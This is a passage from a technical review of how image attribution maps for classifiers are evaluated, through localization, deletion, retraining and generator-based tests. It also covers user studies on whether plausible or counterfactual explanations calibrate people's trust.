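If a mask can make part of a web look like a spider, explanations based on realistic images should be more accurate. This is hard to check because there is no record of what the classifier used in an ordinary photograph. Researchers therefore judge attribution maps by indirect tests, but a map can do well on any of these tests without being faithful.

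### Maps that land on the object

Object localization tests whether a map locates the object a person would name. Agarwal and Nguyen kept the pixels whose attribution exceeded a set fraction of the map's maximum, drew a box around them and compared it with the correct box. They divided the area the two boxes share by the total area the boxes cover, and counted a result below 0.5 as an error. They chose the best fraction for each method on 1,000 images and tested the methods on 2,000 others. The table also gives each method's deletion score, explained later in this section.

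| Method | Fill | Localization error | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Gray | 41.9% | 0.200 |
| SP-G | Inpainting | 38.95% | 0.177 |
| LIME | Gray | 28.05% | 0.136 |
| LIME-G | Inpainting | 26.55% | 0.117 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask | Blur | 29.35% | 0.165 |
| MP2 | Blur | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| MP2-G | Inpainting | 24.03% | 0.131 |
| FIDO | Inpainting | 27.9% | 0.164 |
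| No explanation (whole image as the box, random map for deletion) | – | About 39% | 0.208 |

Each method localized objects better with an inpainter than without one, but the gains were small. LIME's error fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 30 photographs out of 2,000. The learned mask's error fell from 29.35 to 24.03 percent, but the inpainter accounts for only 0.37 points of that drop, or about seven photographs. The rest came from simplifying the search, since MP2, which makes that change but still blurs, reached 24.4 percent.

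Localization also measures whether a map agrees with people about where the object is, so it penalizes maps that correctly show a classifier using a shortcut. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow, a map that highlights the snow is correct but counts as an error, while a map that highlights the dog passes even if the classifier ignored the dog.

An explanation map can score well without using the classifier at all. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated product photographs on the vision encoder PE-Core. They tested explanations of it on 200 real photographs that AI tools had partly edited. In the "pointing game", a map succeeds if its highest value falls inside the edited region. An edge map of the photograph, which ignores the detector, succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for occlusion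 and 56 percent for a blob in the center of the image. Only one method scored higher than the edge map, and it had usable maps for just five photographs.

Overlap with human annotations has the same weakness. Ademi and colleagues compared their maps for hair-color predictions with human annotations of the portraits. They measured how much of the highlighted area lay inside the annotated region (precision), how much of that region the map covered (recall), and the overlap as a share of the combined area. POMELO scored higher on overlap than LIME with its usual fills, especially when it used a normalizing flow. They also report better precision in the main text, but in the appendix they describe precision as about equal and recall as better.

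They acknowledge that overlap doesn't show how well a map captures the classifier's decision. Yet they take the high overlap, along with their own inspection of the maps, as a sign that no misleading cues dominate the dataset. That inference holds only if the maps are faithful, which overlap cannot establish. *There is More to Attention* (2025) measures plausibility and faithfulness separately, using agreement with human gaze for the first and removal tests for the second.

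### Scoring the smallest useful crop

The saliency metric does depend on the classifier. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel above a threshold, enlarges it to the size of a full image and runs the classifier on it. The score is

ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the original class. Lower scores are better. A crop that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.80 scores −1.61 + 0.22 = −1.39. The best possible score is −3.00, for a crop of 5 percent or less that the classifier recognizes with certainty.

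This test needs no fill, but it favors evidence concentrated in one place. If a classifier uses a dog in one corner and snow in the opposite corner, a rectangle around both covers most of the photograph. The enlarged crop may also be out of distribution, because the test stretches it without keeping its proportions. Even if the classifier recognizes the class from the crop, the crop may not contain what the classifier used in the full picture.

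Agarwal and Nguyen found no real difference between LIME and LIME-G on this metric, although the inpainter improved sliding-patch occlusion and MP2. Lindl and colleagues later tested 100 images and reported average scores of −1.63 for LIME, −1.64 for LIME-G and −1.82 for LILI. LILI's lower score is equivalent to a crop about 17 percent smaller than LIME's at the same confidence.

The −1.82 is LILI's best score from four mask-enlargement settings. The other three scores ranged from −1.69 to −1.77, still better than LIME's. But realism alone doesn't explain the scores. LIME-G's altered copies were further from real photographs than LIME's, as measured by FID, yet the two methods scored about the same. With masks enlarged by 8 pixels, LIME-G did slightly better than LILI (−1.74 against −1.69), despite its weaker inpainter.

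### Opposite results on repeatability

LIME chooses its masks at random, so its map can change from one run to the next. Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made the maps more repeatable, while Lindl and colleagues found that it made them less repeatable. The two groups' tests differed in several ways.

| | Agarwal and Nguyen | Lindl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's fill | Gray | Each superpixel's mean color |
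| Altered copies per map | 500 | LIME's default, typically 1,000 |
| Runs and images | 5 runs on each of 1,000 images | 10 runs on each of 100 images |
| What they compared | Whole maps, pixel by pixel | Rankings of the 10 strongest superpixels |
| Measure | Spearman rank correlation | Kendall's W |
| LIME | 0.573 | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | 0.667 | 0.723 |
| LILI | – | 0.852 |

The first column of results is for maps with 50 superpixels. LIME-G also scored better on two other similarity measures. With 150 superpixels and the same 500 copies, both methods became less repeatable, but LIME's repeatability dropped further. Its correlation fell to 0.155, compared with 0.379 for LIME-G.

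Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For 10 runs, it corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of (10W − 1)/9, which gives 0.88 for LIME, 0.84 for LILI and 0.69 for LIME-G in the newer test. LIME-G's result is close to its earlier 0.67, but LIME's rose from 0.57 to 0.88. The comparison is rough because one test ranked pixels and the other ranked only the strongest superpixels. Still, it suggests that the two tests' results differ mainly because LIME's rankings were more consistent across runs in the newer test.

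The change of fill is a likely reason, because mean color keeps more of the picture recognizable than gray does, which gives LIME more variation in the score to fit. The newer test also used more copies to fit LIME, and it enlarged the masks for LIME-G and LILI, which Lindl and colleagues suspect made those two methods' maps less stable. Running gray, mean color and both inpainters with otherwise identical settings would show how much each difference matters.

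A third test fits this explanation. Ademi and colleagues made five maps for each of 80 portraits. The maps varied by far the least when the fill was mean color or blur, and the most when it was black, so the choice among simple fills alone made a large difference. But they measured variation as the distance between maps, which can be small because a fill barely changes the classifier's score and so produces small attributions.

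Repeatable maps are easier to use, but they can be repeatably wrong. The edge map that won the pointing game is identical every time.

### Each fill wins its own deletion test

The deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and tracks the class score. A good attribution map should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with every pixel removed and restores those with the highest attribution first. Both tests remain common for current models. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, uses them to compare explanations of vision transformers.

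Both tests need a fill for the removed pixels. Ademi and colleagues ran them with black, gray, mean color, blur and inpainting, and found that each version of the explanation did best when the test used the same fill. This is expected, because LIME with gray patches estimates how far the score falls when a region turns gray, and a gray deletion test measures almost the same thing.

The deletion test can therefore confirm an error. In one version of the invented husky example, the gray patch itself lowers the classifier's score much more over the snow than over the sky, so an explanation made with gray patches ranks the snow first, although the sky matters slightly more. That ranking scores well on a deletion test that also uses gray, because the classifier's score falls faster when the snow is covered first.

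*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing each map with the best removal order from a brute-force search. It adds that this order would itself be a valid explanation, related to occlusion. A perfect score on the deletion test would therefore mean only that a map matches one kind of occlusion map, made with the same fill the test uses.

Many published comparisons are circular because a new method can outperform others by using the same fill as the test. Ademi and colleagues are reluctant to draw firm conclusions from their own deletion results and call for better measures. They still prefer inpainting as the test's fill because it accounts for how features depend on each other, but this choice would favor explanations that also use inpainting.

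Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion results are more convincing because the test did not use their methods' inpainting fill. It set the removed pixels to zero, which is also how they describe the gray fill in LIME and sliding-patch occlusion. This should have favored those two methods, but their inpainting versions scored better on both ImageNet and Places365. On Places365, ordinary sliding-patch occlusion did worse than random maps (0.256 against 0.215, where lower is better). Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G had the best deletion scores overall, but LIME-G had the lowest scores on both datasets.

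Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the design of a pixel-flipping test affects the ranking of explanation methods. They made 40 versions of the test by varying the fill, the number of superpixels and the classifier, then ranked several methods with each. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. They point out that anyone could promote a method by choosing the version in which it did best.

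Their solution is to run the test in both directions and subtract:

score = area when the least important regions go first − area when the most important go first

A random map scores 0 and the best possible score is 1. If the fill lowers both curves equally, subtracting one from the other cancels the effect. This scoring reduced the number of rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighboring, low-ranked methods. The subtraction cannot correct a fill that affects some regions more than others, as in the husky example.

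They also used Shapley values to estimate the advantage of using the same fill in the explanation as in the test. One version filled regions with a flat mean color, and the other used cv2, an older inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. The version that matched the test scored higher both times, by 0.47 to 0.40 in the cv2 test and by 0.04 in the mean-color test. The best method without Shapley values scored 0.35 in the cv2 test, below even the mismatched Shapley version.

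How realistic an image looked to people was also a poor predictor of how a classifier would react. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe still recognized photographs largely covered in flat patches, probably because its training had included heavily altered images. An older ResNet-50 did not recognize them. Inpainting may therefore help less with classifiers that have already learned to ignore flat patches.

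Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that the deletion and insertion tests contradicted each other. They proposed a test that, instead of removing pixels, adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and measures how much accuracy falls. The plain gradient did best, but the test favored it, much as a matching fill would. The gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change to the pixels affects the score fastest, and the test makes small changes in the direction of the map. The paper also reports that networks trained to resist noise had more plausible maps, but these were not consistently more faithful.

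### Retraining after removal

An older way to deal with unfamiliar fills is to train a new classifier on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues call this "remove and retrain" (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a set share of the highest-ranked pixels, up to 90 percent, with the mean color.
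3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and compare the average with the result of removing random pixels.

If accuracy falls faster than it does with random removal, the map has found pixels that carry information about the class.

ResNet-50 classified 76.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images rather than from a lack of usable information. With retraining, several popular gradient-based methods were no better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

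In a simpler test, Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative. They deliberately removed features according to the worst ranking, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

ROAR has two main weaknesses, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both. The retrained network is not the one the maps explain, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant clue is gone. The second weakness is a serious problem when a classifier relies on a shortcut. If the classifier relies on snow and a faithful map marks the snow, a network retrained without snow can learn to recognize the dog. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the map scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative in the dataset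 more than which pixels the original classifier used.

The test also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments needed 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, a later paper that revisits such tests, likewise describes conflicting rankings and prohibitive computing requirements.

### Using a generator in the test

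A test can keep the original classifier and make the removals realistic instead. In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) did this with photographs that have outlines of each object's parts. Their inpainter replaced whole parts in the order of importance given by each attribution map. They rejected LaMa, the inpainter used in LILI, because it tended to restore the missing parts, and chose one that filled the space with background.

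Beyond Intuition, an explanation method for transformers, had a clear advantage when the test masked parts of the image but lost this advantage when the test inpainted them. Inpainting made the most difference for a conventionally trained transformer. Two others, trained using partial views of images, gave similar scores whether parts were masked or inpainted.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses a generator to paint in the classifier's second-choice class.

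1. Find out which classes Stable Diffusion can draw. It generates 20 images from each class name, and a class qualifies if the classifier recognizes at least half of them.
2. Keep only test photographs whose second-choice class qualifies.
3. Reduce the attribution map to squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
4. Mask the highest-ranked 10 percent of the squares and let Stable Diffusion fill them, using the name of the second-choice class as the prompt. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50 percent.
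5. Run the classifier on each result. If its first choice is not the target class, the score is 0.
6. If it is, make a new attribution map for the target class. The score is the share of its top pixels that either lie in the edited area or already ranked at the top for that class in the original photograph.
7. Average the scores over all the photographs.

Suppose a classifier's first choice for a photograph is "husky" and its second is "wolf", and a map marks the face as most important. Stable Diffusion is then used to paint part of a wolf there. If the classifier's first choice changes to "wolf" and 80 percent of the new map's top pixels meet the condition in step 6, the score is 0.80.

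Cohen and colleagues judged the new test by how well it separated real attribution maps from random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average separation for ResNet-50 was 0.49 with the new test, compared with 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with pixel deletion and 0.22 with the mean color. The advantage was larger for two older convolutional networks. For a vision transformer, the new test separated the maps about as well as blur or mean color did.

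Separation from random maps doesn't prove accuracy, because Stable Diffusion may work better with compact regions. Cohen and colleagues note that it handles isolated pixels poorly, which is why they use squares. Random maps select scattered squares, where it would be hard to paint a recognizable wolf. The same limitation may explain why Grad-CAM and FullGrad did better on their test, while SmoothGrad, whose maps are more scattered, did better on the usual tests. Cohen and colleagues attribute SmoothGrad's success on those tests to the unnatural images that scattered deletions produce, and both explanations could be partly true.

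The generator also restricts which images the test can use. Only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes qualified for ResNet-50, and 704 for the transformer. Photographs are likely to be excluded if the classifier's second-ranked class is something Stable Diffusion draws badly, such as a very specific breed. If the generator adds a convincing wolf, the prediction may change even though the original pixels there had little effect on it.

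The weighting in step 6 does not solve this problem. It relies on the explanation method under test, and it gives the highest score to a map that never changes. For example, a fixed blob in the center of the image would score 1 every time the classifier's answer switched to the target class, because its top pixels would be the same before and after the edit.

Cohen and colleagues then asked 22 people to choose between maps in cases where their new test and an older one ranked different methods first. Across 656 responses, the participants strongly favored the maps that the new test had ranked first. Cohen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. The responses show that the preferred maps were more plausible, but they would establish that these maps were also more faithful only if the new test had already proved to be a good measure of faithfulness.

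Chanchal and colleagues, like Kelly and colleagues, object that a generator adds another black box. Repeating the test with a second generator would at least show whether the ranking depends on Stable Diffusion. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* repeated its test with a second inpainter, and its main finding, a gap between people and models, held with both.

### Tests on current models and tests with a known answer

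In their recent detector study, Kuturin and colleagues directly compared agreement with people and dependence on the model. They blurred the regions that each map marked as important and compared the drop in the detector's output with the drop from blurring regions marked by a random map. Of 17 maps, 12 clearly beat the random map on the partly edited photographs, and 8 did on a separate set of 60 fully generated images.

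Methods that did well on this test did not always locate the edit well. Occlusion was among the best methods at lowering the detector's output, but its overlap score was 0.256, compared with 0.462 for a blob in the center. Another method beat the random map on both sets of images but located the edited regions less accurately than the random map. The edited region is an imperfect reference because some editing tools also changed pixels outside it. For one tool, typically about a third of the changed area lay outside the requested region.

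These results also depend on the detector and the fill. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map clearly outperformed the random one on it. On that version, the superpixel methods had an advantage when the test's fill was blur but a disadvantage when it was mean color. Kuturin and colleagues tested the newer detector only with blur, which is also occlusion's fill. They also did not test inpainting.

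A more reliable approach is to decide in advance what the classifier can use. Hoyer and colleagues did this, for example, by planting background textures in images of digits, as described in the previous section. Their method located the textures well using a flat color as the fill, so realistic inputs are not always necessary. But they compared it only with gradient-based methods, not with a version of their method that used inpainting.

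*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids replacement pixels by training the classifier on generated pictures of artificial birds, some with parts missing. A bird without one of its parts is then in distribution, so the change in the classifier's output when a part is removed shows how much that part mattered. Investigators can compare this change with the attribution map. However, a method that explains a classifier trained on artificial birds well may not do as well on photographs.

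*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) introduces a misleading cue that covers more pixels than the real one and varies less in position. These properties make the cue easy for a classifier to learn. They also help expose counterfactual methods biased toward small edits, which may change the smaller, real cue instead of the misleading one the classifier uses.

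Agarwal and Nguyen, Lindl and colleagues, and Ademi and colleagues include no planted cue in their comparisons of fills. If every husky in the training set had a colored tag in the corner, an inpainter trained on the same pictures might paint the tag back, just as it can restore the snow, while one trained on other photographs would probably remove it. A test with a planted cue should therefore vary how often the tag appears with huskies and which pictures the inpainter is trained on, and include gray and mean-color fills for comparison.

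## How plausible explanations affect users' trust

An attribution map that finds a planted cue is still of little use if the people who see it draw the wrong conclusions. Many studies test whether explanations make people trust a classifier, but "trust" can mean at least three things. Reported trust is how much people say they trust the classifier, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is acting on the classifier's answer, such as by accepting it or changing one's own answer to match. Calibrated trust is trust that matches the classifier's actual accuracy. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance.

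People can rely on a system they don't understand. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define trust as psychological confidence and reliance as practical dependence, which may be based only on a good track record.

Calibration also has to hold for individual cases. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. A user who accepts 80 of its answers at random trusts it at the right overall rate, but will accept about 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject about 16 of the 80 correct ones. An explanation improves calibration only if it helps users see which answers to reject.

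Filling the removed parts of an image more realistically could affect users' trust, depending on what they are shown. Users who see the altered photographs can judge what changed, but those who see only a heatmap can't tell whether inpainting or gray patches produced it. For them, the fill matters only if it changes which regions the heatmap highlights. A user study may also vary something other than the fill, such as how well the explanation matches users' expectations, or whether they see a heatmap or a counterfactual image.

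### Judging a classifier on images that experts understand

The main argument for showing people realistic altered images is that they can judge them from experience. A radiologist knows what healthy and diseased lungs look like but has no experience of lungs with a gray square over them. If a counterfactual image shows how the X-ray would have to change for the classifier to call it healthy, the radiologist can check whether the signs of disease have gone. If a chest tube has faded and the lung looks the same, the classifier probably relied on the tube. The radiologist can spot this mistake because the image is realistic but the reason for the classification is implausible.

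*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) makes a similar argument about explanations in general. Doctors can verify a classifier's decision, and may spot an error, by judging how well the explanation agrees with what they know. The paper also requires explanations to be faithful, since a doctor who examines an unfaithful explanation is checking reasons the classifier did not use.

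*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people cannot make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible to them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes plausibility among the properties a good explanation should have, because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

Designers of counterfactual methods often assume they know what people will find plausible. Some keep the altered image close to the original, and others change only features that seem sensible to change. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that no direct evidence links these properties to people's judgments.

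Experts may also reject images that a generator or an algorithm treats as acceptable. *MiMICRI* (2024) describes a tool that recombines parts of heart scans to make counterfactuals. The counterfactuals helped medical experts reason about the classifier but were not always clinically plausible, so the explanations could cause errors. The paper suggests that experts may be more cautious about explanations than the non-experts in most studies.

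### Persuasion without faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate faithfulness without human judgment of how good an explanation looks. People cannot recognize a faithful explanation by sight, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They consider this possibly the worst case, since the judge believes the explanation and may act on it.

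They also warn against treating users' better decisions as proof that an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject the answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the system had used.

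A second paper by the same pair, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), explains how training can produce misleading explanations. In its example, one network selects words from a film review and another uses only those words to classify the review as positive or negative. The first network could learn that reviews mentioning Iran tend to be negative, while its training also rewards it for selecting words that people would give as reasons. It could then classify a review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only the word "disappointed". An image classifier's explanation could leave out its reliance on snow in the same way.

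Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that designing explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue. Users ask for an explanation to understand a decision, but an explanation designed to be plausible is meant to persuade them that the decision is right. These purposes conflict most when the decision is wrong.

The weakness of overlap scores described in the previous section is part of what *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the "pitfall of plausibility". Such scores are common all the same. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that reported a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than used any other criterion. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

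Jin and colleagues recommend against choosing or training explanation methods for plausibility. They dispute that people need plausible explanations to understand a model. If a classifier recognizes a bee by the flower it is sitting on, a heatmap of the flower may be confusing. A caption naming the flower as the evidence makes the explanation clear, though still implausible.

Jin and colleagues are mainly concerned about plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. These make people more likely to accept an error. Jin and colleagues also expect them to damage trust in the whole system once people discover the error, but they do not test this. They cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

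### When a person and a classifier can outperform both

Jin and colleagues prove that plausible explanations cannot make a person and a classifier more accurate together than the better of the two alone, if plausibility is unrelated to whether the classifier is right. Suppose the person accepts the classifier's answer with probability p and otherwise uses their own. In simplified form,

team accuracy = p·(classifier's accuracy) + (1 − p)·(person's accuracy)

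If a doctor accepts a classifier's answers regardless of whether they are right, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the doctor's and the classifier's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. In an invented example, the doctor is right 70 percent of the time and the classifier 80 percent. If the doctor accepts 86 percent of the classifier's answers in this way, the team's accuracy is 78.6 percent, slightly worse than the classifier's.

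Now suppose the explanations tend to look convincing only when the classifier is right, so the doctor accepts 95 percent of its correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. The doctor still accepts 86 percent overall, but if the doctor's own accuracy is the same on every kind of case, the team's accuracy becomes

0.80 × 0.95 + (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) × 0.70 = 0.858

or 85.8 percent. The improvement comes entirely from accepting different answers, not more of them.

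The proof assumes that whether a doctor accepts the classifier's answer depends only on how plausible the explanation is. A doctor who accepts the answer mainly when unsure of their own could outperform both the classifier alone and the doctor alone, without any explanation. Still, the result shows why a rise in trust is not enough evidence that explanations help.

To find out whether plausible explanations increase acceptance, Jin and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons gave their own judgment, saw the classifier's answer with a heatmap, and then made a final decision. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the classifier and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed.

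The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps changed anyone's mind. Many surgeons will have reached the same answer before they saw the classifier's, and people may rate a map more highly when it supports a conclusion they already hold. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each scan was, but not for each surgeon's first judgment. They acknowledge that agreement is only a weak sign of acceptance. The study did not deliberately vary the realism of any image, the plausibility of the maps or the type of explanation.

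They also compared 16 explanation methods on a tumor classifier, measuring plausibility by how much of the highlighted area lay inside the tumor. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced more misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that makes all its maps more plausible also makes its maps for wrong predictions more plausible. Their earlier work on tumor grading gives a more informative figure, a correlation of around 0.3 to 0.4 between a map's plausibility and the quality of the classifier's decision. Plausibility is therefore only a weak guide to whether to accept an answer.

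### Counterfactual images compared with heatmaps

User studies of counterfactual images provide evidence on whether experts can judge a classifier better when they see a realistic alternative. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained one generator to add signs of pneumonia to X-rays of healthy lungs and another to do the reverse. An X-ray that passed through both had to come out nearly unchanged, which discouraged irrelevant edits. They also penalized the generators when the classifier did not assign the altered image to the other class. With this penalty, 94.7 percent of the altered images changed the classifier's answer, compared with 37.8 percent without it.

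They then tested these images on 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. One group saw counterfactual X-rays, another saw LIME's highlighted superpixels, and a third saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Each person looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier got wrong, and predicted the classifier's answer for each.

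The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than the LRP and LIME groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanations and more often said that the classifier looked for cloudiness in the lungs. They reported more trust than the LRP group (p = 0.03), but the difference from the LIME group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although the paper's abstract describes trust as significantly better than in both groups.

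Mertes and colleagues varied the type of explanation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of realism. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the classifier relied on, while a counterfactual also shows what would have to change to alter the prediction. In this task, the counterfactual may also have revealed the prediction itself. If moving the slider made the lungs clearer, the classifier had presumably classified the original image as pneumonia.

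The higher trust is also hard to count as a benefit, because it wasn't better calibrated to the classifier's accuracy. The classifier was wrong half the time, and participants had little chance to discover this because they learned its answer after each X-ray, but apparently not the correct diagnosis.

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) comes closer to measuring calibration because it separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, examined 240 X-rays in which a classifier had detected one of six conditions. Half of the detections were false. The radiologists saw each case twice, once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

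| Predictions | Change in confidence with the counterfactual video | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| False | +0.04 | 0.57 |

Users' confidence in correct predictions rose slightly, but their confidence in false ones did not fall, as it ideally would have. The gap between the two grew by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of that increase is about 0.09, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The study found that only one of the two changes in confidence was significant, but this doesn't show that the changes differ from each other.

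The results for individual conditions are more encouraging but rest on only 40 X-rays each. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some of the false cases, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the video made this obvious by shrinking the port. One radiologist also began to suspect that the classifier relied on the chest tube to detect collapsed lungs. Realistic images are supposed to help experts in this way, but the study again changed the type of explanation and also switched from still images to video.

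*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger advantage for counterfactuals that are not realistic images. Its method identifies the features that would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. For example, a dog would need stripes to be classified as a thylacine, an extinct striped marsupial. The method finds these features by modifying the network's internal responses. A dialogue system then chooses which comparison to show, based on an estimate of what the user already understands.

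Participants studied the classifier's answers to 25 images, usually with explanations, and then predicted its answers to 8 new ones without help. Akula and colleagues call success at this "justified trust". It is closer to understanding than to ordinary trust, because someone who knew exactly when a bad classifier would fail would score highly.

| What non-experts saw | Justified trust |
|---|---|
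| No explanation | 21.4% |
| LIME | 46.1% |
| Counterfactual features, without the dialogue system's choices | 69.1% |
| Counterfactual features, chosen by the dialogue system | 72.1% |

Each group had only 12 people, and the researchers removed noisy features and explanations by hand. Even so, most of the improvement over LIME came from the counterfactual features and very little from the dialogue system. Naming what would have to change may therefore explain much of the advantage that *GANterfactual* found, even without realistic images.

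### People seldom lose trust because of a bad map

Other experiments kept the type of explanation the same but made some explanations worse. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph, usually with a model's prediction in view. Some participants also saw a heatmap. The heatmap came from the model itself, from a second model that had learned to use background brightness, or from a random process that highlighted areas near the edge of the picture. The prediction always came from the same good model, so only the quality of the heatmap varied.

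| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the map that relied on the background | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's predictions helped people guess more accurately, but adding maps made no significant difference. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction, and the faulty maps did not significantly reduce it. The last column shows ratings of whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, not ratings of trust. Even the random maps scored well above the middle of that scale.

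Some participants noticed that the maps were faulty. One wrote that the model was poor at recognizing faces but that its ages sounded mostly right, so they accepted its estimates. That was reasonable. A faulty map is evidence against a model, but in this experiment the evidence was misleading because the predictions were good.

The lack of a significant effect also does not rule out a real one. The confidence intervals included random maps moving people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's predictions, and good maps moving them up to 1.08 years closer. Chu and colleagues describe effects of this size as 30 to 40 percent of the usual distance.

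Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also varied the classifier's accuracy, but used text instead of images. Participants labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labeled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. Some saw highlights on the four words that most influenced the classifier's answer, some saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights. The table shows average reported trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the 286 participants with valid responses.

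| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than the explanation did. Random highlights reduced trust in the classifier with 76 percent accuracy, while the faulty maps in the age experiment did not reduce trust. This difference may be because people can judge for themselves whether a word is offensive but are unsure how anyone estimates age from a face.

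With the most accurate classifier, explanations lowered reported trust, but people who saw them followed its mistakes more often. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw faithful highlights abandoned a correct label to follow it 36 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random highlights and 6 percent for no highlights. These percentages are based on few cases, because each group had about 32 people and each person had at most one opportunity to make this error.

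Neither experiment tests the case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg most, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Such an explanation might highlight the face, or the offensive word, when the model used something else. This is more dangerous than a random map. A random map is both unfaithful and implausible, so people have some chance of noticing that it is wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues leave the plausible but unfaithful case for future research.

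Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, another name for attribution maps. The maps improved people's performance in some studies, but quite commonly had no effect or even did harm. Müller left out ratings of trust, explaining that earlier studies often found that maps raised reported trust without improving how well people and classifiers worked together.

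The maps' effect depended on the task. When people classified images themselves with the classifier's help, the maps usually helped only if the classifier was right. When people judged the classifier, for example by predicting its answers, the maps usually helped only if the classifier was wrong. The first pattern is more worrying for everyday use, because people who rely on a classifier most need help when it makes mistakes.

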